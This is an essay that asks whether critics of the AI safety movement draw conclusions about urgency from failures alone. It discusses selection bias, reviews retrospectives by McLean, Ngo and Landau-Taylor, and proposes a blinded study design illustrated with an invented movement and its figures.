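Whether critics count only failures matters in AI safety because many people in the field feel short of time. Urgency will therefore accompany most of the movement's failures and most of its successes, whether or not urgency affects the outcome.

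### When a list of failures is enough

Choosing cases by their outcome can be the right way to test a claim about a necessary condition, as Douglas Dion argued in *Evidence and Inference in the Comparative Case Study* (1998). Someone who believes that serious failures happen only under urgency can test that by examining failures, because a single unhurried failure would refute it. Successes can't refute it, since the belief allows for urgent actions that turn out well. In the invented movement, the five unhurried failures refute it.

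Even if every known failure had been urgent, the critic would need to know how common urgency was among all actions. Suppose the critic starts out thinking it equally likely that only urgent actions fail and that urgency is unrelated to failure. If three-quarters of all actions are urgent, five failures picked at random would all be urgent about 24 per cent of the time by chance. Finding five such failures should therefore raise the critic's confidence that only urgent actions fail from 50 to about 81 per cent, and it would take 11 to pass 95 per cent.

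A list of failures is also fine for explaining one particular mistake. An engineer investigating why a bridge fell doesn't need a sample of bridges that stayed up, at least until she recommends changes to how people build bridges.

People can also make the opposite error and see too few failures. Jerker Denrell pointed out in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that people who study business mostly see firms that survived. Risky strategies produce some big winners and many bankruptcies. Because the bankrupt firms disappear, an observer who compares the survivors will think risk-taking was more profitable than it was.

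Missing records could also make urgent action look safer than it was. Suppose that 12 of the 15 urgent failures in the example were small projects that folded without leaving a public record. An investigator would later find 45 urgent successes and three failures, a failure rate of about 6 per cent. If the five unhurried failures all happened in established organisations with good archives, their rate would still be 25 per cent. Urgent actions would then appear to fail about a quarter as often as unhurried ones, even though the true rates were equal.

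The UK's AI Safety Institute lasted long enough to be counted. If another government had hurriedly planned a testing unit in 2023 and then abandoned it, that unit would probably not appear on anyone's list.

### What the critics collected

Four texts from 2024 to 2026 show how people who find fault with the movement choose their examples.

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked each whether the AI safety community had made, or was making, any big mistakes. He had no standard question about what it had done well, so by design his material covers only failures. He chose interviewees for their seniority, their range of opinions and backgrounds, and how easily he could reach them. Many of them criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the movement's oldest organisations, but nobody from MIRI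 was available to interview.

The most common complaint, from nine interviewees, was that the movement relied too heavily on abstract theory. Eight called it too insular, and six thought it communicated badly. People worried about AI had helped to found OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and five interviewees thought the existence of these companies was probably a bad thing. These figures are minimums because McLean didn't raise every topic with everyone. The eight interviewees who didn't complain about abstract theory may well have agreed with the nine who did.

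Urgency is not among the main themes McLean reports. The closest is a remark that researchers who post their work on LessWrong share it sooner than they could through journals, but with weaker review. Some complaints were instead that the movement acted too late. Three people thought it had neglected public campaigning and policy for too long, and Ben Cottier thought it should have been better prepared for AI risk becoming mainstream news. One interviewee, Ajeya Cotra, wanted more work on testing models' behaviour, partly because she doubted there was time for research on their inner workings to succeed.

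The interviews also contain a few successes. Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, because ChatGPT had shown the public what AI could do and got governments interested. McLean acknowledged that his questions were skewed towards the negative, and said he came away fairly optimistic.

### Ngo's retrospectives

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI before turning to theoretical research on how intelligent agents reason, comes closer to the urgency critique. In *What just happened?*, a series of retrospectives, Ngo (2026) argues that researchers who set out to make AI safe did a great deal to make it more powerful. His examples include early work at OpenAI on larger language models and on training them with people's ratings of their answers, a technique that later helped make ChatGPT usable. He calls this pattern "pessimization", the tendency of people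 to bring about the opposite of what they say they want.

Ngo drew on his own career and on projects that fit this pattern, so he too chose his examples largely by their outcome. He would have had little reason to include a safety project that had no effect on AI's capabilities. But he traces how particular people justified particular decisions, and this evidence can support a historical claim without a count of successes.

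Most of the causes he identifies have little to do with time. Researchers found it easy to invent reasons why their own work would do more good than harm, especially when it brought money and status. They were afraid to criticise powerful people, and they told themselves that someone else would build the technology anyway. This last belief is about inevitability rather than urgency, since a person can think an outcome is certain and still expect it to take 50 years. In a race, though, it can also make time seem short, because people fear that a rival will get there first.

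Ngo writes that people in the field often feel they need to have an impact soon, and that fear of failing narrows their vision. He also suspects that the first step for many people who could help repair the field is to "panic less about short timelines", meaning forecasts that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years. He therefore accepts part of the urgency critique, but treats urgency as one of several causes of the field's problems.

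He used to attribute the founding of OpenAI, the example critics use most, to Silicon Valley's habit of acting quickly, but he now thinks that explanation is too charitable and blames a desire for power.

One of Ngo's other examples is a mistake of delay. Holden Karnofsky, who directed Open Philanthropy's early grants on AI, first heard MIRI's arguments about AI risk in 2007 but did not fund work on it until 2015. In Ngo's account, Karnofsky waited because MIRI lacked prestigious supporters, then made a similar mistake by giving most of the money to prestigious institutions, including $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

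Ngo names several things he admires, including the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's conduct at OpenAI, campaigns to pause or stop AI development, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky in Time and, to some extent, the OpenAI board. Several of these were urgent acts, so he does not entirely omit good examples of urgency, but he praises them for courage and says little about their results. He also gives some credit to Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving for leaving AI companies to work in government. Irving went to the British Institute, the main counter-case, which Ngo mentions only as Irving's new employer.

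A reader who replied to Ngo noticed a gap in this record similar to Denrell's. At a retreat in early 2023, the reader's research group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, but wrote none of them up because it did not want to speed up AI development. The reader pointed out that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take, and that the group struggled to keep staff and raise money. Kokotajlo, by contrast, could become known for leaving OpenAI on principle only because he had joined it first. Most lists will therefore leave out successful restraint, whether urgent or unhurried.

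### Two other accounts

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that campaigners who warned that AI would be immensely powerful inspired entrepreneurs to build it, and that the same warnings will lead the American government to develop it for military purposes. He notes that members of the movement hold key posts in the American and British governments. Defenders would count this as a success, but he considers it part of the danger.

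He attributes the mistakes to false assumptions about how institutions respond. He also writes that people who want to slow AI development imagine it would lead to more careful decisions but cannot explain how. He is discussing the companies' pace rather than the campaigners', but a reader who accepted his argument would have less reason to expect that the movement would have decided better with more time.

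A reader in the EA Forum discussion *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* blamed incompetence among AI safety leaders and cited the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023. Ngo gives the board partial credit because he was judging whether people stood up to someone powerful, not how well they did it. Neither presents the attempt as a mistake caused by lack of time, although it would be an obvious example of one.

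The fourth text, the LessWrong series *Have we already lost?* (2026), hardly fits the charge of counting only failures. Its author, who admits to having written it very quickly, concludes that the movement has not passed the point of no return. The first part sets out the movement's plan as of 2024, the second gives reasons for growing pessimism about that plan, and the third gives reasons for optimism. The series is about the movement's prospects, so it would be unfair to cite it as an attack on urgency.

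| Text | How the author chose cases | Place given to successes | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| McLean | Asked 17 experts about big mistakes | A few, in passing | Too much theory, insularity, poor communication |
| Ngo | Drew on his career and on projects that made AI more capable | A few, praised mainly for courage | Self-serving reasoning, fear of the powerful, deference to prestige, with urgency as a lesser cause |
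| Landau-Taylor | Extended one past pattern to governments | Treats growing influence as a danger | False assumptions about institutions |
| *Have we already lost?* | Reviewed a plan from 2024 | A whole part on optimism | Asks about prospects |

Critics of the movement do mostly collect failures, as the defenders' premise says. But the premise is about people who judge urgency, and of the three critics who explain the movement's mistakes, only Ngo attributes them even partly to urgency. McLean and Landau-Taylor gave no verdict on urgency, so leaving out fast successes can't have distorted one.

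Anna Salamon warned about urgency, but her evidence was a sample of people, so adding the Bletchley Park summit would not have improved it. To support the charge of biased sampling, a defender of fast action would need to find a critic who both blames urgency and infers its effects from a collection of failed actions.

### One disaster against many successes

Critics can reply that counting is the wrong approach, because one grave and irreversible failure may outweigh dozens of successes. Adam Gleave told McLean that the AI safety community's record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world". He could believe that and still accept that most of what the community did went well.

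Suppose, for example, that each success in the invented movement adds 2 points and each failure subtracts 1. Urgent and unhurried actions then both average 1.25 points. If one of the 15 urgent failures were instead a disaster that subtracted 100 points, the urgent average would drop to −0.4. The unhurried average would stay at 1.25, and both kinds of action would still fail 25 per cent of the time.

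The reply is right that failure rates alone are a poor guide, because they count a badly checked list of signatures and the founding of a company that sets off a race as one failure each. But a single disaster is very weak evidence of what caused it. If every action in the example carried the same tiny risk of disaster, the one disaster would still have a 75 per cent chance of falling among the urgent actions, because there were more of them.

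Defenders of urgent action face the reverse problem, because 60 urgent actions without a disaster would not prove that urgency is safe. If each action carried a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, the chance of getting through all 60 unharmed would still be about 5 per cent.

A critic who weighs failures by their size must also weigh successes and delays that way. If one of the 45 urgent successes had prevented a harm of 100, the average for urgent actions would rise back to about 1.2. If an unhurried group misses the only chance to get a treaty, that loss is also irreversible.

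People disagree about how much harm was done. Critics usually cite the founding of OpenAI and of Anthropic as the great disaster. Five of McLean's interviewees regretted that the leading companies existed, but Bernardi thought OpenAI might have been a good thing. Ngo says he is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. He objects that people who achieve the opposite of their stated goals should not be trusted with power, and this objection applies even if the unintended result turns out to be good.

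### Governments and small groups

A second reply is that the counter-cases are the wrong kind of case. The Institute and the summit were government projects, so ministers and the Treasury could restrain anyone who acted rashly. There may be no such check when a few friends start a company or a funder makes a large grant.

This reply is strong. In the British cases, people acted urgently inside an institution with its own checks, so the cases can't show how well people decide without them. A defender also can't assume that a private group under the same pressure would have developed those checks.

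However, the reply does not rule out every counter-case. The pause letter and the statement on extinction came from small private organisations that felt short of time. Both documents make a fairer comparison with other private decisions, and their results were mixed.

Even so, a public statement commits its organisers to much less than a company does. They can correct a letter the next day, whereas investors, staff and competitors will soon make a new company very hard to close. The most useful comparison would be with large private commitments that people made slowly. Karnofsky, for example, hesitated for a long time before funding AI safety, and Ngo considers that delay a mistake too.

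### Successes that may not last

Critics can also question whether the successes are real. Landau-Taylor would expect a government's growing interest in AI to end in a military programme. Ngo includes persuading the American government to take advanced AI much more seriously in his list of strategies that could repeat old mistakes. Others might call the summit's declaration empty because it didn't oblige anyone to do anything.

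The claim that nothing was achieved is the easier one to check. The declaration did not bind AI developers, and anyone who expected it to is right to call it a failure. But developers fixed flaws after the Institute's tests, and it is hard to count that as nothing.

The claim that a success will do harm later is harder to answer, because no amount of good news can refute it. Some researchers defended speeding up AI with a claim of this type, that unused computing power would otherwise build up and cause a more dangerous jump later. Ngo himself makes the good objection that this is in a sense unfalsifiable, because its supporters can always imagine a world worse than this one. Critics who say the Institute may yet turn out badly are in a similar position unless they say what would go wrong, how the Institute would cause it, and by when.

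Landau-Taylor's prediction specifies a mechanism that can be checked, in which campaigners' warnings draw governments into building powerful AI themselves. The American government was most interested in testing models in 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos. This suggests the technology alarmed officials more than campaigners did, although campaigners may have helped officials understand it.

Anyone who withholds final judgment on apparent successes should do the same for apparent failures. Someone who judged California's SB 1047 just after the governor vetoed it would have called it a failure and missed its later contribution to SB 53.

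### Panic and speed

A final reply is that the critics object to panic, so successes that were quick but calm do not count against them. Ngo advised people to panic less, but he did not tell anyone to work slowly. Salamon, too, accepted all-out effort in a short emergency.

Critics who take this position lose some of their own evidence, because they can count a quick failure against urgency only if they show that the people responsible were panicking. They also can't dismiss every counterexample. Ian Hogarth's Financial Times essay shows that he felt strong fear, yet he worked carefully at the Taskforce two months later.

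A critic could answer that Hogarth was afraid but did not panic. That may be true, but if "panic" means fear that leads to bad decisions, then panic leads to bad decisions by definition, and no case could show otherwise. The claim is testable only if critics can recognise panic by signs that don't depend on the result. These might include refusing to hear advisers, considering only one option, or dropping a routine check that would have taken an afternoon.

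### Designing a fair test

A better test would start with a list of actions that nobody has yet sorted into successes and failures. Investigators might define an action as any decision by an AI safety group or funder to found an organisation, publish an open letter, sponsor a bill, or spend more than $1 million. They would then gather every example from a fixed period, using grant databases, company registers, legislative records and the organisations' own announcements. If there were too many, they could take a random sample.

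Memory is a bad source for such a list, because people remember triumphs and disasters better than projects that quietly ended. Investigators should search for abandoned projects and ask organisations about proposals they rejected. They will still miss many decisions not to act, such as the research group's decision to keep its ideas to itself.

Coders would then record urgency, haste and speed separately. For urgency, they would read memos, emails and speeches from before the result was known and judge how strongly the people involved believed that time was short. For haste, they would work from a list of checks suited to each kind of action, such as outside review of a bill or verification of signatures on a letter, and note which ones the organisers skipped. They would measure speed in days.

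The coders should not know how each action turned out. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a result as more predictable once it has happened, would otherwise lead them to see panic in the actions that failed. At least two people should code each action independently, and the investigators should report how often the coders disagreed.

The invented movement shows why separate records matter. Its 80 actions might divide as follows:

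| | Actions | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent, hasty | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Urgent, checks kept | 40 | 5 | 13% |
| Unhurried, hasty | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Unhurried, checks kept | 16 | 3 | 19% |

The totals are the same as before: 25 per cent of urgent actions failed, as did 25 per cent of unhurried ones. But a third of the urgent actions were hasty, compared with a fifth of the unhurried ones, and half of all hasty actions failed. In this movement, urgency made people more likely to skip checks, and actions that skipped them failed more often. This doesn't show in the overall rates because people who felt urgency but kept the checks did slightly better than their unhurried colleagues. The right advice would be to protect the checks, and telling everyone to feel less urgent might achieve little.

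Investigators also have to fix the date and standard of judgement in advance. They might assess every action two years and five years after the decision, since SB 1047 shows how much the answer can change. They would ask whether the action achieved its organisers' original stated aims, and would score serious harms separately so that an average doesn't hide a disaster. The judges should include people from outside the movement and should not see the urgency scores.

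Urgent actions are often harder, as buying protective equipment was in 2020, so investigators should compare actions of similar size, difficulty and reversibility. They should also keep government projects apart from private ones. Dividing the cases in these ways leaves fewer in each group.

The main obstacle is likely to be the small number of cases. Suppose that 10 per cent of unhurried actions and 30 per cent of urgent ones fail. Investigators would need about 62 actions of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standards. If they had only 60 urgent and 20 unhurried actions, and 25 per cent of each group failed, they could not rule out that urgency raises or lowers the failure rate by up to about 22 percentage points.

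The movement may not have taken 62 important unhurried actions. If so, a count could at best detect very large effects, and investigators would also have to study individual decisions closely. They could make future tests easier by asking organisations to record, when they make each large decision, how long they think they have, which checks they are skipping and what result they would regard as a failure. Critics and defenders could agree on what to record now, before either side knows which answers will favour it.
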